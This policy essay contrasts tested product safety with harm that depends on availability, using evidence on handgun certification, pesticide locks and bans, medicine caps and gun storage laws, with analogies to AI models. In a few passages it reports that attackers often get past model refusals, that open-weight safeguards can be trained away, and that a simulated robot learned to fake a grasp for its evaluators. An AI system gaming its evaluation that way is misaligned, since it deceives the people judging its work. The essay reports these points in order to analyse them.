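# Artifact safety and availability risk: when is it right to call an AI model safe?

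## Safety of a thing and risk from its availability

People call a dangerous product safe in two senses. An engineer usually means that it behaves properly under test, as when a brake holds or a cap stays shut. A public health researcher wants to know how many people in a population are harmed, and whether that number changes when the product becomes easier or harder to get. A product can do well by one standard and badly by the other. An AI developer may call a model safe because it declined dangerous requests in testing, but the harm that follows depends partly on who has access to the model's capabilities.

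### A handgun that passes its tests

California law applies the engineer's standard to handguns. Since January 2001, dealers there have been allowed to sell a new handgun only if the model has passed firing, safety and drop tests, with exemptions for private transfers, collectors' pieces and a few other cases, according to the California Department of Justice's *Handguns Certified for Sale*. Under the California Penal Code, a model that doesn't meet the standard is an "unsafe handgun". A pistol needs a manual safety device. Pistols added to the approved list since July 2022 also need an indicator showing when a round is in the chamber and, if the magazine is detachable, a mechanism that prevents the gun from firing without it.

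The manufacturer then gives three unmodified guns to an independent laboratory, which fires 600 rounds from each under *Penal Code section 31905*. Every gun must fire its first 20 rounds without a malfunction and all 600 with no more than six malfunctions, and no working part may break in a way that raises the risk of injury to the user. The same three guns then undergo the drop test in *Penal Code section 31900*. The laboratory loads each gun with a cartridge case that has a primer but no powder or bullet, and drops it about one metre onto concrete in six positions, including upside down, on the grip and on the muzzle. The model passes if no primer fires. Under the California Code of Regulations, the laboratory then reports the gun to the state as "not unsafe", a modest description that fits the test results.

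The drop test protects people from a gun that goes off by accident. The firing test mostly rewards reliability, since a pistol that fires every time does better than one that jams. Neither test measures what people do with a working gun.

Studdert, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Handgun ownership and suicide in California*, followed 26.3 million adults who had not previously acquired a handgun, for up to twelve years from October 2004. Men who became owners died by suicide at about 3.3 times the rate of men who did not, and women at about 7.2 times the rate, after adjustments that included age, neighbourhood and ownership of rifles or shotguns. A study of this kind cannot show that the gun caused the whole difference, because some buyers may already have been at higher risk. But all of the follow-up came after California began requiring safety tests for new handgun models in 2001, so, apart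 from exempt sales, the new handguns these people bought were models that had passed.

### Two definitions

Two labels help keep these judgements apart, though neither is an established term. Artifact safety is how a product or model behaves when someone tests it by itself, for instance whether a lock holds or a model refuses. Availability is how many people can get a capability, how quickly, at what cost and with what checks. Availability risk is the harm in a population that rises or falls with that availability.

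That last definition covers only harm that rises or falls with availability. If everyone who failed to get a handgun went on to do the same harm by some other means, handguns would carry no availability risk in this sense, however many deaths involved them. Saying that something carries availability risk also doesn't settle whether a government should make it scarcer, because that decision depends on the benefits of availability as well.

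A little arithmetic makes the independence of the two ideas visible. Suppose that N households own a handgun. Let d be the yearly deaths per household from faulty design, such as a gun that fires when it falls, and let u be the yearly deaths that a properly working gun adds per household, compared with the same household without one. The total is then roughly

N × (d + u).

A drop test lowers d but doesn't change u or N. (Treating u as fixed is crude, since it surely differs between households and may change as ownership spreads.) A certified pistol that sits in millions of homes has excellent artifact safety, with d close to zero, but can still carry a large availability risk because of N and u. An antique revolver that would fire if it slipped off a table has very poor artifact safety, which should worry its owners. But if only a few dozen survive, all in collectors' cabinets, N is so small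 that the revolver adds very little to the state's deaths, and making it a little easier or harder to buy would change almost nothing.

### Three kinds of intervention

People can reduce the harm from a dangerous thing by putting a barrier in front of each use, limiting who can get it, or removing what makes it dangerous. All three approaches have counterparts in AI.

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and let people use the models only through the developers' own services, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a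 year behind the leading closed ones in capability.

A child-resistant cap on a medicine bottle is a safeguard on use, because anyone who opens the bottle has to get past it each time. The closest equivalent in AI is a refusal, a model's trained tendency to decline requests that its developer judged harmful. A refusal leaves the model's underlying skill in place, just as the cap leaves the medicine unchanged, so the protection depends on how well the barrier withstands people who try to get past it. The *International AI Safety Report* summarised tests in November 2025 in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, even though models had become more resistant over the year. Developers have responded by layering safeguards so that a single failure does not necessarily lead to harm.

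A prescription works differently, because the pharmacist checks the customer once, at the counter, and refuses anyone who doesn't have one. The AI counterpart is restricted access. The developer of a closed model can ask users who they are, limit a risky model to vetted customers, watch for abuse and close accounts. A developer who publishes the weights gives up these controls. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, points out that developers cannot recall a model after release and that users can undo its built-in safeguards by further training. The decision about access therefore also affects the safeguard on use, because the people the model is meant to refuse can now change the model itself.

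Removing a hazard changes the product itself and leaves it on sale. The standard example is household gas. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* lists the detoxification of domestic gas among the policies that have restricted access to poisons, alongside moving medicines from open sale to prescription and limiting pack sizes. Households went on cooking with gas, and nobody had to remember to lock it away or show a document to use it. Capability removal applies the same idea to AI. A developer builds a model to lack a dangerous skill, instead of training it to decline to use the skill. If that works, the model can't use the skill even for someone who gets past its refusals.

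Public health researchers call the last two approaches, limits on access and removal of the hazard, means restriction. It prevents harm by making the means of doing it harder to get, or less dangerous, for a whole population. Most of the research concerns suicide. *Means restriction for suicide prevention* (2012), a review in *The Lancet*, defines the term as limiting access to lethal methods. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, describe it as typically a change in policy or in the physical environment, such as a law on medicine sales or a barrier on a bridge. Researchers judge a measure by the death rate from the restricted method and, where they can, the rate from all methods together, to account for people who switch to another method. Steeg and colleagues found 20 systematic reviews, which drew on 179 separate studies, and rated 12 of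 the reviews as critically low in quality.

Workplace safety has an older, similar ranking. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety, puts eliminating the hazard at its source first and protective equipment last. That order is a reasonable starting guess for other fields, but it comes from workplaces, where hardly anyone is trying to get past the guard on a saw or otherwise reach the hazard.

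The boundaries between these interventions are less clear in practice. A locked gun cabinet is a safeguard on use for the adult with the key, but much closer to an access limit for a teenager in the house without one. California's design tests have also limited supply. From 2013 the state required new semiautomatic pistols to stamp an identifying mark on the cartridges they fired, and manufacturers found it virtually impossible to add models to the approved list, according to CRPA's *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta* (2026). CRPA is the gun-rights group behind the lawsuit that led a federal court to block the requirement in 2023, and the state added 25 models under that ruling on 3 September 2026. Still, a short list of models is a weak limit on availability when a buyer who cannot get the newest pistol can buy an older one.

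Another California law comes closer to the problem with AI models. It stops gun shops from selling certain pistols that an owner can easily make fully automatic, and the federal government sued to overturn it in July 2026, as ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Trump administration sues California, Virginia over new gun laws* (2026). Such a pistol could pass every drop test. The legislators are worried about what a buyer can turn it into afterwards, which a laboratory will not discover by testing guns exactly as the factory ships them. Similarly, testing an open-weight model's refusals on the day of its release does not show how it will respond after someone modifies it.

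### The same distinction under other names

Writers on AI have drawn parts of this distinction before. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) described a pattern he often saw in policy proposals, in which a developer builds a system and someone evaluates it, after which it is either sent back for more work or released. He found this fairly natural, since a faulty brake line endangers the public only once the car is on the road. But he thought it inadequate on its own for advanced AI, first because evaluators cannot yet reliably predict a finished system's later behaviour from its behaviour in tests. For example, a simulated robot trained with human feedback to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Second, a sufficiently capable system could do serious harm during development,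 before anyone decides whether to release it.

Both objections are about the test, which may mislead or come too late. Availability risk would remain even if the test were perfect and done in time. Even if the California laboratory is entirely right about the pistol, the number of pistols in homes matters just as much. Korzekwa's argument therefore supports only part of the case against calling a tested model safe. He was careful not to overextend it. He said he was not an expert in real product regulation, and he thought rules of this type might work well in combination with others.

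In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) approach AI safety from safety engineering. They use "downstream" safety to mean the traditional practice of assessing a system in the setting where people will use it. In their example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply. If the same robot goes to a factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work. The large AI developers mostly practise "upstream" safety, evaluating what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, largely without reference to any particular use. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to defeat a model's safeguards succeed at rates in the tens of per cent, whereas a traditional engineer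 might demand fewer than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation. They argue that whether the AI figure is tolerable depends on the context of use, which the developers' frameworks mostly leave out.

They also discuss an idea that applies well to the handgun. Engineers used to look for failures and assume that a system working as intended was safe. More recently, especially in the car industry, they have begun to examine the "safety of the intended function", or whether the system is safe when nothing goes wrong. The deaths counted by u in the arithmetic above happen when the handgun works as intended.

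Even so, the distinction between upstream and downstream approaches is not the same as the one between artifact safety and availability risk. A downstream assessment of the care-home robot covers one setting, so it does not need to include how many robots there are. Upstream frameworks already partly address availability; one threshold that Google DeepMind uses is whether a model would let non-experts easily develop known biological threats. Both approaches have difficulty with people who download a general-purpose model and use it directly for whatever they like, a case that McDermid and colleagues mention only in passing. A downstream engineer argues that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment, but in this case nobody has defined the application or the environment. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and deny that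 safety is a property of a model at all.

### When does harm follow availability?

Availability does not necessarily matter more than safeguards. A good cap on a widely sold medicine might prevent most of the serious poisonings, in which case it would make sense to improve the cap and leave sales unrestricted. Or the cap might stop only people who were never at much risk. The same two possibilities exist for a widely used model that refuses dangerous requests. Which one holds depends on how many people give up at the first obstacle, how many switch to another product or model, and how many keep trying until they get past it. For AI, it also depends on marginal risk, which is how much a new release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. For guns and medicines as much as for models, the question is when harm depends more on availability than on the safeguards on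 each use.

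## Safeguards on each use: locks, storage and caps

How much a lock prevents depends on who is trying to open it. A locked box usually stops a small child, but not the adult who bought it and has the key. Researchers have studied pesticide containers in Sri Lanka, guns in American homes and child-resistant caps on medicine bottles. Locks and caps worked much better in some of these cases than in others.

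### A trial of locked boxes in Sri Lanka

In many rural districts of Sri Lanka, pesticide poisoning is the most common form of self-harm. People often act on impulse, so a lock that delayed them seemed sensible. The World Health Organization, the pesticide industry and the International Association for Suicide Prevention all promoted locked storage, although pilot studies had shown little more than its popularity with farmers. In *Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning*, Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues (2017) tested whether it prevented poisonings.

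Their trial covered 180 villages in the North Central Province, with 53,382 households and about 224,000 people. A computer program randomly assigned half the villages to receive containers. In those villages, 20,457 households that farmed or had recently used or stored pesticides got a tough plastic box with a lock, developed over four years of piloting. The researchers recommended burying the box, partly so that nobody would sell it on to another village, and checked two weeks later that it was in place. After that they left nearly all the households alone for three years, apart from posters and a reminder at farmers' meetings every six months, because no health service could keep up more frequent visits across a whole country. Staff who didn't know which villages had boxes collected cases from hospitals, police and coroners.

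Among people aged 14 or older, there were 611 cases of pesticide self-poisoning in the villages with boxes and 641 in the others, or 293 and 318 cases per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year). The rate ratio was 0.93, meaning a 7% lower rate with the boxes. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.80 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from a 20% lower rate to an 8% higher one. Pearson and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a reduction of one third, and they recorded more cases than they had expected, which made their estimate more precise. A large benefit is therefore very unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

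More people died by suicide, by any method, in the villages with boxes than in those without (82 against 67). Numbers this small could easily differ by chance, and the researchers found no evidence that people had switched to other forms of self-harm.

The boxes' poor results probably weren't due to people no longer locking them. When the researchers surveyed about a quarter of the households at the end, 53% of homes in the villages with boxes were locking pesticides away at least sometimes, against 5% in the other villages. The 53% understates how much the boxes were used, because many homes had no pesticide to lock up. Of the 4,264 surveyed homes that did store some, 3,698 (87%) locked it away at least sometimes, though they may still have left it unlocked on many days.

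The timing is better evidence against blaming fading use. If that had been the problem, the boxes should have done best in the first year, when they were new. But cases were about 7% lower in the first year and 12% lower in the third, a difference well within chance. The boxes also didn't do noticeably better in villages where nearly every household was eligible for one.

A rough calculation gives some idea of how little each lock did. The boxes raised the share of homes that locked pesticides away by 48 percentage points. If cases occur evenly across homes, and a lock prevents a share s of the cases in its home, then the boxes should cut cases by

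0.48 × s.

A 7% cut makes s about 15%. Even a 20% cut, the most favourable end of the confidence interval, makes s only about 40%.

The most likely reason is that teenagers and adults in a farming household either have the key or know where it is. A few patients told hospital staff that they had taken the pesticide from one of the study's own containers. But Pearson and colleagues did not compare people who had a key with people who didn't, so the trial can't confirm this explanation. A box could also fail because someone left it open that day, or because the person got pesticide from a shop or a neighbour. A lock ought to protect children under 14 best, but they had only 18 cases of pesticide poisoning in the villages with boxes and 15 in the others, far too few to show whether it did. The researchers concluded that limiting availability, by removing the most hazardous pesticides from farming,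 would probably prevent more deaths.

One way to take the key out of the home is to store everyone's pesticides in a shared village locker. Pearson and colleagues suspected that farmers would use a shared locker even less, since they would have to leave their fields and walk into the village to reach it. Researchers in Gujarat, India, planned a trial that includes a community store, but it also includes a school programme and training for health workers. Sethi and Eddleston (2021), in *Problems with studying community-level pesticide storage to prevent suicide*, pointed out that such a design cannot show what any one of the three contributes. (Eddleston also worked on the Sri Lankan trial.)

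Pesticide sellers can also act as a safeguard. SLCTR's *Trial of Pesticide Vendor Training to Reduce Pesticide Self-poisoning in Rural Asia* (2019), an entry in Sri Lanka's register of clinical trials, describes a two-hour course that teaches sellers to recognise customers at high risk of self-poisoning and refuse to sell to them. Sellers learn to watch customers' behaviour, check for drunkenness and ask questions that a real farmer could answer. This avoids the problem of the household key, but the seller has to judge a stranger's purpose from a short exchange, much as a model does when it decides whether to refuse a request. The researchers planned to introduce the training area by area and count hospital admissions for poisoning, and for other self-harm in case people switched methods. They expected to finish by the end of 2022. The entry was last modified in January 2022 and lists no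 results, which leaves open whether trained sellers prevent poisonings.

### Guns behind locks

American research on gun storage offers a better test of the idea that locks protect people who don't have the key, because adults in a home usually have the key and teenagers usually don't. *Firearm Storage and Firearm Suicide* (Miller, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) uses a national survey of people who died in 1993, in which interviewers asked relatives and others how the household stored its guns. It covers 725 people who lived in a home with guns and died by suicide, 606 of them by firearm and 119 in some other way.

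Comparing those two groups is a clever way to test locks, because a locked cabinet can keep someone from a gun but doesn't affect access to other methods. If locks prevent firearm suicides, homes with every gun locked should be rarer among the people who died by firearm than among those who died another way.

Among adults, the results showed no clear association. The odds ratio for having every gun locked was 1.15, where 1 means no association, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.95. It was 1.29 for men and 0.58 for women, both with wide intervals that include 1.

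The results were very different for teenagers and young adults aged 15 to 20. In 50 cases, the researchers knew how the household stored its guns. All 7 of the young people who had died in another way came from homes with every gun locked, compared with 17 of the 43 who had died by firearm. If storage had nothing to do with the method, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 3 or 4 times in a thousand (ignoring the survey's weights). But the comparison depends on seven people, so I would not use it to estimate the size of the effect.

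Locks also fail for some teenagers. The 17 young people died by firearm even though every gun at home was reportedly locked.

Miller and colleagues explain the contrast by who has the key. Adults in a home with guns are more likely than their children to be able to open the cabinet, and men are more likely than women to own the guns, which would put women in between. The pattern fits, but the interviewers in 1993 didn't ask who in the household owned the guns, so the researchers had to infer who controlled the lock from age and sex. The relatives may also have been wrong about storage, and homes may have changed since. According to a more recent survey they cite, nearly a quarter of US adolescents in homes where every gun was locked could get to a loaded one within five minutes. The explanation therefore works better if "having the key" means being able to open the lock in practice, which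 many teenagers can do even though their parents never gave them a key.

An earlier analysis of the same 1993 survey, by Shenassa and colleagues, concluded that owners who kept their guns locked or unloaded were at least 60% less likely to die by firearm suicide, based on a comparison with people who had died of natural causes. Miller and colleagues reply that people who died by suicide without a gun stored their guns much like those who died with one. The same comparison would therefore make locks appear to protect against suicide by other methods too, even though a gun lock had nothing to do with those deaths. The difference must come largely from something about the households other than the locks.

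A newer study of soldiers has the same difficulty. In *Firearm Storage and Carrying Practices and Suicidal Behaviors*, Dempsey, West and colleagues (2026) analysed survey answers from 6,561 current and former US soldiers who owned guns. Compared with soldiers who kept their guns unloaded, those who kept a gun loaded and unlocked had about 1.5 times the odds of suicidal thoughts in the past month and about four times the odds of a suicide attempt in the past year. But the researchers asked about storage and suicidal behaviour in the same survey, so the answers cannot show which came first. Soldiers who often carried another weapon, such as a knife or a club, also had much higher odds of a recent attempt. That makes it plausible that unlocked guns are partly a sign of distress or fear, and Dempsey and colleagues suggest using these habits as indicators of risk.

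Many US states try to change how people store guns through child-access prevention laws. These laws make gun owners legally responsible when a minor gets hold of a gun they failed to secure, and the strictest punish careless storage even if no child touches the gun. The US research organisation RAND (2026) covers 18 types of policy and 207 studies in the final scheduled edition of its gun policy review. It rates the evidence that these laws reduce firearm suicides, homicides and accidental shootings among young people as "supportive", its highest grade, according to the military news site We Are The Mighty.

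A high rating for the evidence doesn't mean the effect is large. MacAllister, Miller and Swanson (2025), in *The effect of child access prevention laws on adolescent suicide*, note that the studies behind RAND's 2024 rating estimated reductions in youth firearm suicide ranging from 10% to 76%. They reanalysed one of those studies, by Kivisto and colleagues, which had estimated that the laws cut adolescent firearm suicides by 13%. That study had also found a 9% fall in adolescent suicides without a firearm and a 6% fall in firearm suicides among adults. A law about locking up guns should hardly affect suicides without a firearm, and most adults who die by firearm suicide could open their own locks. So some of the apparent benefit probably comes from other differences between states with and without the laws.

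The correction divides Kivisto and colleagues' rate ratio for adolescent firearm suicide, 0.87, by a comparison ratio. Dividing by 0.913, the ratio for adolescent suicides without a firearm, gives about 0.95, or a 5% reduction. Dividing by the adult ratio, 0.944, gives 0.92, or 8%. Both confidence intervals include no effect. The correction goes too far if the laws help adults, such as a spouse who doesn't have the key. Miller and Swanson also worked on the 1993 study, so the two papers are not independent checks on each other.

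The results for homicide are also puzzling. RAND's *Firearm Use and Storage Restrictions Associated with Reduction in Firearm Deaths* (2020) describes an analysis of three kinds of state gun law between 1980 and 2016. According to OPB's *Study*, a news report on the work, child-access laws were the most effective of the three, and about equally effective for suicides and homicides. Terry Schell, one of the researchers, said it was unclear why. If the laws worked only by keeping teenagers away from their parents' guns, they should mainly reduce deaths that involve teenagers. Perhaps the laws also discourage some people from keeping a gun, or perhaps this estimate has the same problem that MacAllister and colleagues found in the other estimate.

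The laws can get more guns locked up only if owners respond to them, and many don't seem to. MacAllister and colleagues cite survey research in which about half of gun owners did not know whether their state had such a law, and owners in states with one were no more likely to secure their guns. Lu and Berg (2026), in *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage practices among households with children*, examined 26,466 gun owners with children in 24 states. They found that the laws were associated with lower odds of keeping a gun loaded and unlocked, but only in states whose gun laws were otherwise permissive. Given these studies, a modest benefit for young people is plausible, but there is little reason to expect one for adult owners.

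### Child-resistant caps and the lulling effect

Child-resistant caps should be the easiest case for a safeguard on use, because they are meant to stop toddlers, but the official US test is fairly forgiving. Testers give children aged about three and a half to four the closed package for five minutes, then show them how to open it and give them five more. The package passes if at least 80% of the children still haven't opened it. Adults must also be able to open it, and since the 1990s the adult panel has consisted of people aged 50 to 70, because older people tend to leave off caps they struggle with.

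The United States began requiring safety caps for aspirin in 1972 and for most oral prescription drugs in 1974. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), the economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that the aspirin rule had achieved little. Poisonings among young children had already been falling, and he found no significant drop beyond that trend after the caps were introduced. Bottles with safety caps accounted for 40% of aspirin poisonings in 1972 and 73% in 1978. He also estimated about 3,500 additional poisonings a year among children under five from other painkillers, which did not yet need the caps.

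Viscusi suggested two ways a cap could backfire. People who find it a nuisance leave it off, which leaves the bottle unprotected. Parents who trust it may also grow careless about where they keep medicines, including those with ordinary caps. He called this carelessness the lulling effect. The rise from 40% to 73% alone is weak evidence for this effect, since capped bottles will account for more poisonings as more homes have them. The extra poisonings from other painkillers are more worrying, because a cap on one bottle doesn't protect a child who opens another.

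Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which runs the packaging rules, took a much more favourable view of the caps. In *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996), he used yearly deaths of children under five from 1964 to 1992 and allowed for the long-term decline and changes in how many drugs people took. He estimated that the caps had cut the death rate by up to 45%, or about 460 deaths between 1974 and 1992. In *The Effectiveness of Child-Resistant Packaging for Aspirin* (2002), he studied the product Viscusi had examined and estimated a 34% reduction, or about 90 deaths prevented between 1973 and 1990.

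Viscusi and Rodgers disagree partly because Viscusi's main results concern poisonings, most of which are not fatal, while Rodgers counted deaths. A cap that slows a child down could prevent deaths without much changing the number of children who swallow something. Counts of poisonings depend on how readily parents report them. Rodgers also had about a decade more data.

Both economists also had to guess what would have happened without the caps. Child poisonings were falling before 1972, and a small change in how fast they are assumed to have kept falling makes a big difference to the estimated effect of the caps. Pearson and colleagues assigned their boxes at random, but nobody did the same with caps across towns, so neither economist could check his guess against a comparison group.

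Rodgers has the better evidence on whether the caps saved children from the medicines they covered. He measured deaths, which matter most, and his estimates already include the effect of any carelessness with those same medicines. But he did not study the painkillers without safety caps, where Viscusi thought carelessness had done most of its harm. Both could be right, because the caps may have prevented deaths from aspirin and also made some parents less careful with medicines that lacked them.

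### Upkeep and misplaced trust

The toddler, the teenager and the gun owner meet much the same kind of barrier, and it becomes less useful as the person becomes more able to open it. Upkeep is also harder when people are protecting themselves. A parent who puts the cap back on is protecting someone else and has good reason to do it properly, but an adult who locks up a gun for his own protection has to keep the lock working against himself, possibly during a crisis. Pearson and colleagues describe locked storage as an active form of prevention, which requires a family to keep hiding the key and replacing broken locks for as long as it keeps pesticides.

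Carelessness can undo a weak barrier much more easily than a strong one. Suppose that a barrier stops a share b of dangerous encounters, and that people who trust it relax enough to increase the number of encounters by a share g. Harm then changes by a factor of

(1 + g) × (1 − b).

If the barrier stops half of the encounters, carelessness has to double their number to cancel the benefit. If it stops only a tenth, an increase of about 11% cancels it.

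The Sri Lankan researchers worried about something like this before they began, because farmers often keep pesticides in the fields and a locked box might encourage them to bring the chemicals home. Households put 95% of the boxes within the home compound and 4% in the field, though the researchers saw no sign that this had increased self-harm. Gun locks may be a more serious case. Among the American families where teenagers said they could get to a locked gun within minutes, most of the parents believed their child couldn't do it without an adult's help.

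## Restricting availability: bans, gun access and pack sizes

Sri Lanka had been banning its most dangerous pesticides for years before researchers handed out locked boxes there. The government banned products from farming as they became common in self-poisoning. *Emerging pesticides responsible for suicide in rural Sri Lanka* cites an estimate that the country's overall suicide rate has fallen by 70% since 1995. It also gives a figure of 93,000 lives saved, mostly through these bans.

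A ban protects people even if they have the key to a locked box, and it works without continued effort from families. But the figure of 93,000 depends on an estimate of what the suicide rate would have been over two decades without the bans, which nobody could observe. The same problem affects research on guns and medicines.

### Pesticide bans in three countries

*Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)* (Rubbo, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research published since 2017 on pesticide bans, along with the best earlier studies. Sri Lanka phased out three pesticides between 2008 and 2012. From 2011 to 2015, its pesticide suicide rate fell by 50% and its overall suicide rate by 21%. At the end of 2000, Bangladesh banned every pesticide in the World Health Organization's most hazardous class. Between 1996 and 2014, pesticide suicides fell by 65% and all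 suicides by 25%.

In October 2012, South Korea banned the sale of a pesticide that had accounted for 61% of the country's deaths from pesticide poisoning. One study, which adjusted for several social and demographic differences, found that the risk of pesticide suicide was 39% lower after the ban. The overall suicide rate, which had been rising, began to fall.

The Bangladeshi figures fit together well. If a method accounts for a share p of all suicides, and a ban cuts deaths by that method by a share c, then total suicides should fall by

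p × c,

provided that nothing else changes and nobody turns to another method. Pesticides accounted for 44.7% of suicides in Bangladesh at the start, so a 65% cut should have lowered the total by about 29%. The reported fall was 25%.

An earlier review by the epidemiologist David Gunnell and colleagues (2017) gave lower figures. *National or population level interventions addressing the social determinants of mental health* (Shah, Walker and colleagues, 2021) reports that the review found bans in countries such as these three cut pesticide suicides by 24 to 40% and all suicides by 8 to 24%. The figures probably differ mostly because they use different baselines. The larger falls in Sri Lanka and Bangladesh are relative to an earlier year, while Gunnell and colleagues compared death rates with those expected without a ban.

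### How researchers estimate the expected rate

To estimate an expected rate, researchers take the yearly deaths from before the ban and fit a trend to them. Many use negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more from year to year than pure chance would produce. They then extend the trend past the date of the ban and compare it with what happened. The estimated effect is

1 − (observed rate ÷ expected rate).

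Suppose a suicide rate was already falling by 5% a year before a ban. Without the ban, it would be about 23% lower after five more years. If it actually fell by 40%, the ban's estimated effect is a reduction of only about 22%, because the observed rate is 60% of the starting level and the expected rate was 77%. Correcting for the trend can also increase the estimate. If the rate had been rising by 5% a year and the ban stopped the rise, a before-and-after comparison would show no benefit, but after five years the rate would be about 22% below the expected one.

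China's bans probably reduced pesticide suicides more in rural areas than in urban ones, even though the rural rate fell less. Between 2006 and 2018, the rate fell by 57% in less urban areas and by 67% in more urban ones. But the urban rate was already falling before the bans and did not fall any faster afterwards. The rural rate had been rising, and it began to fall after the bans of 2008 and 2016.

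Rubbo and colleagues count only five of the 27 studies in the 2017 review as dealing properly with earlier trends, compared with six of the nine newer studies. Four of those five older studies found that both pesticide suicides and total suicides fell. The exception was a study from Colombia.

Even a careful projection assumes that the old trend would have continued without a ban, but other events can also change a trend. Inner Mongolia, a region of China, introduced policies to reduce poverty at about the time of its third ban, so rising living standards may partly explain its 49% fall in pesticide suicides. In Kerala, an Indian state that introduced its own bans, pesticide suicides fell by 48%, but total suicides were 3% higher at the end of the study.

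The best evidence that the bans worked is that deaths fell where a ban should have had an effect and not elsewhere. In South Korea, pesticide suicides fell sharply in rural areas after the ban, while the urban trend didn't change. Between 1987 and 2010, Taiwan restricted several pesticides that caused few deaths, and suicides did not fall. After it banned one that caused many, pesticide suicides in 2020 were 44% below the expected number. A general improvement in the economy or health care would not easily produce that pattern.

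In one less favourable South Korean analysis, the link between the ban and pesticide suicides was only marginal after researchers adjusted for unemployment, divorce, the amount of pesticide sold and several other factors. Adjusting for pesticide sales may be a mistake, though, since a ban could prevent deaths partly by reducing sales.

### Milder rules and the effect on farming

Governments can also restrict who may buy a pesticide instead of banning it, for instance by licensing users. Shah and colleagues report that restrictions short of a ban did not always reduce deaths. Lim and colleagues concluded that bans worked better than licensing in their 2021 review, *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*.

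That is plausible, since a licensed farmer still brings the pesticide home, where he and his family can reach it. But most of the licensing rules that Lim and colleagues examined date from 1960 to 1975 and most of the bans from 1984 to 2012, so they were also comparing different decades, and often different countries.

Several South Asian countries reduced suicides through pesticide bans without affecting agricultural output, according to *Suicide by pesticide poisoning in India* (Bonvoisin, Utyasheva and colleagues, 2020). One likely reason is that farmers still had other products to use. The most hazardous pesticides make up only a small proportion of the total used worldwide, according to *Banning highly hazardous pesticides saves the lives of young people*.

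National output is a crude measure, however, because it could stay steady even if some farmers paid more for a substitute or lost part of a crop. Much of this research also comes from one network of scientists. Gunnell, Michael Eddleston and Duleeka Knipe all worked on both the Rubbo review and the Indian study, and Eddleston belongs to a university centre devoted to preventing pesticide suicides. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but an independent study by agricultural economists would help check the claim about crops.

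### Gun owners in California

No American state has banned handguns the way Bangladesh banned highly toxic pesticides, so researchers have had to study gun availability less directly, for example by comparing people who buy a handgun with people who don't. Studdert and colleagues built their California cohort because earlier studies were fairly small and none seemed to have followed people from the time they became owners.

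The higher suicide rate among owners came mainly from suicides with a gun. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* reports that men who became owners died by firearm suicide at 7.8 times the rate of other men, and women who became owners at about 35 times the rate of other women. *Handgun purchasing characteristics and firearm suicide risk* (Schleimer, Kagawa and Laqueur, 2021) reports that the risk was highest in the month after a purchase, when buyers died by firearm suicide at about 100 times the rate of non-buyers. The risk was still raised twelve years later.

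These numbers are seriously confounded, meaning that something other than the gun may explain the difference. Some people buy a handgun because they are already suicidal, and the first-month figure probably reflects many such buyers. The later years are better evidence, because someone who bought a gun during a crisis is less likely to still be in it ten years later.

Buyers might also differ in some lasting way, such as having more depression or drinking more. For a rough calculation, suppose that a hidden trait multiplies the risk of suicide by ten and that 5% of non-owners have it. About 42% of male owners would need to have the trait for it alone to explain the men's overall ratio of 3.3. It could not explain the women's overall ratio of 7.2 even if every female owner had it. Several traits together might explain more, and the calculation does not cover people who were suicidal when they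 bought the gun, whose risk could be far more than ten times higher.

Women who live with a new handgun owner are a useful comparison because they didn't buy the gun themselves. Their risk of suicide rose by about 50%, and the increase came from suicides with a gun. Another analysis of the same Californian data, corrected for bias, found that owners' risk fell by about as much when they got rid of their guns as it had risen when they acquired them. Neither result is conclusive, because a household may be going through other changes when it buys a gun or gives one up. But it is hard to find a single hidden trait that would explain both results and the original difference.

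RAND's essay *The Relationship Between Firearm Availability and Suicide* concludes that the research is consistent with the claim that guns increase the risk of suicide but does not rule out some other explanations. It adds that the theoretical arguments are strong enough for people and policymakers to reasonably assume the claim is true.

### Permits and waiting periods

Even if owning a gun raises the risk of suicide, a law about buying guns might not reduce that risk much. In the arithmetic for handguns, N was the number of households that already own one. A waiting period delays new purchases and a permit rule prevents some, but neither affects the guns people already have.

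Comparing states with strict and lax gun laws doesn't show whether the laws prevent suicides, because strict states tend to have fewer guns to begin with. RAND finds that household gun ownership is associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates between states, more than any other factor it examined. A strict state might therefore have a low suicide rate even if its laws did nothing. The better studies follow the same states before and after a law changes, and compare them with states where the law stayed the same.

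A study by Edwards and colleagues did this for 1990 to 2013 and found that purchase delays substantially reduced firearm suicides, according to Medical Xpress (2018). Edwards estimated that about 600 fewer people a year would die if the 32 states without a delay adopted one. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026), a more recent working paper, made the same kind of comparison and also found a reduction.

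Waiting periods also seem to lower suicide rates less in counties near a state without one. Arnold and Priestley found this in county death records from 1991 to 2019, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026). This suggests that the laws work by making guns harder to get.

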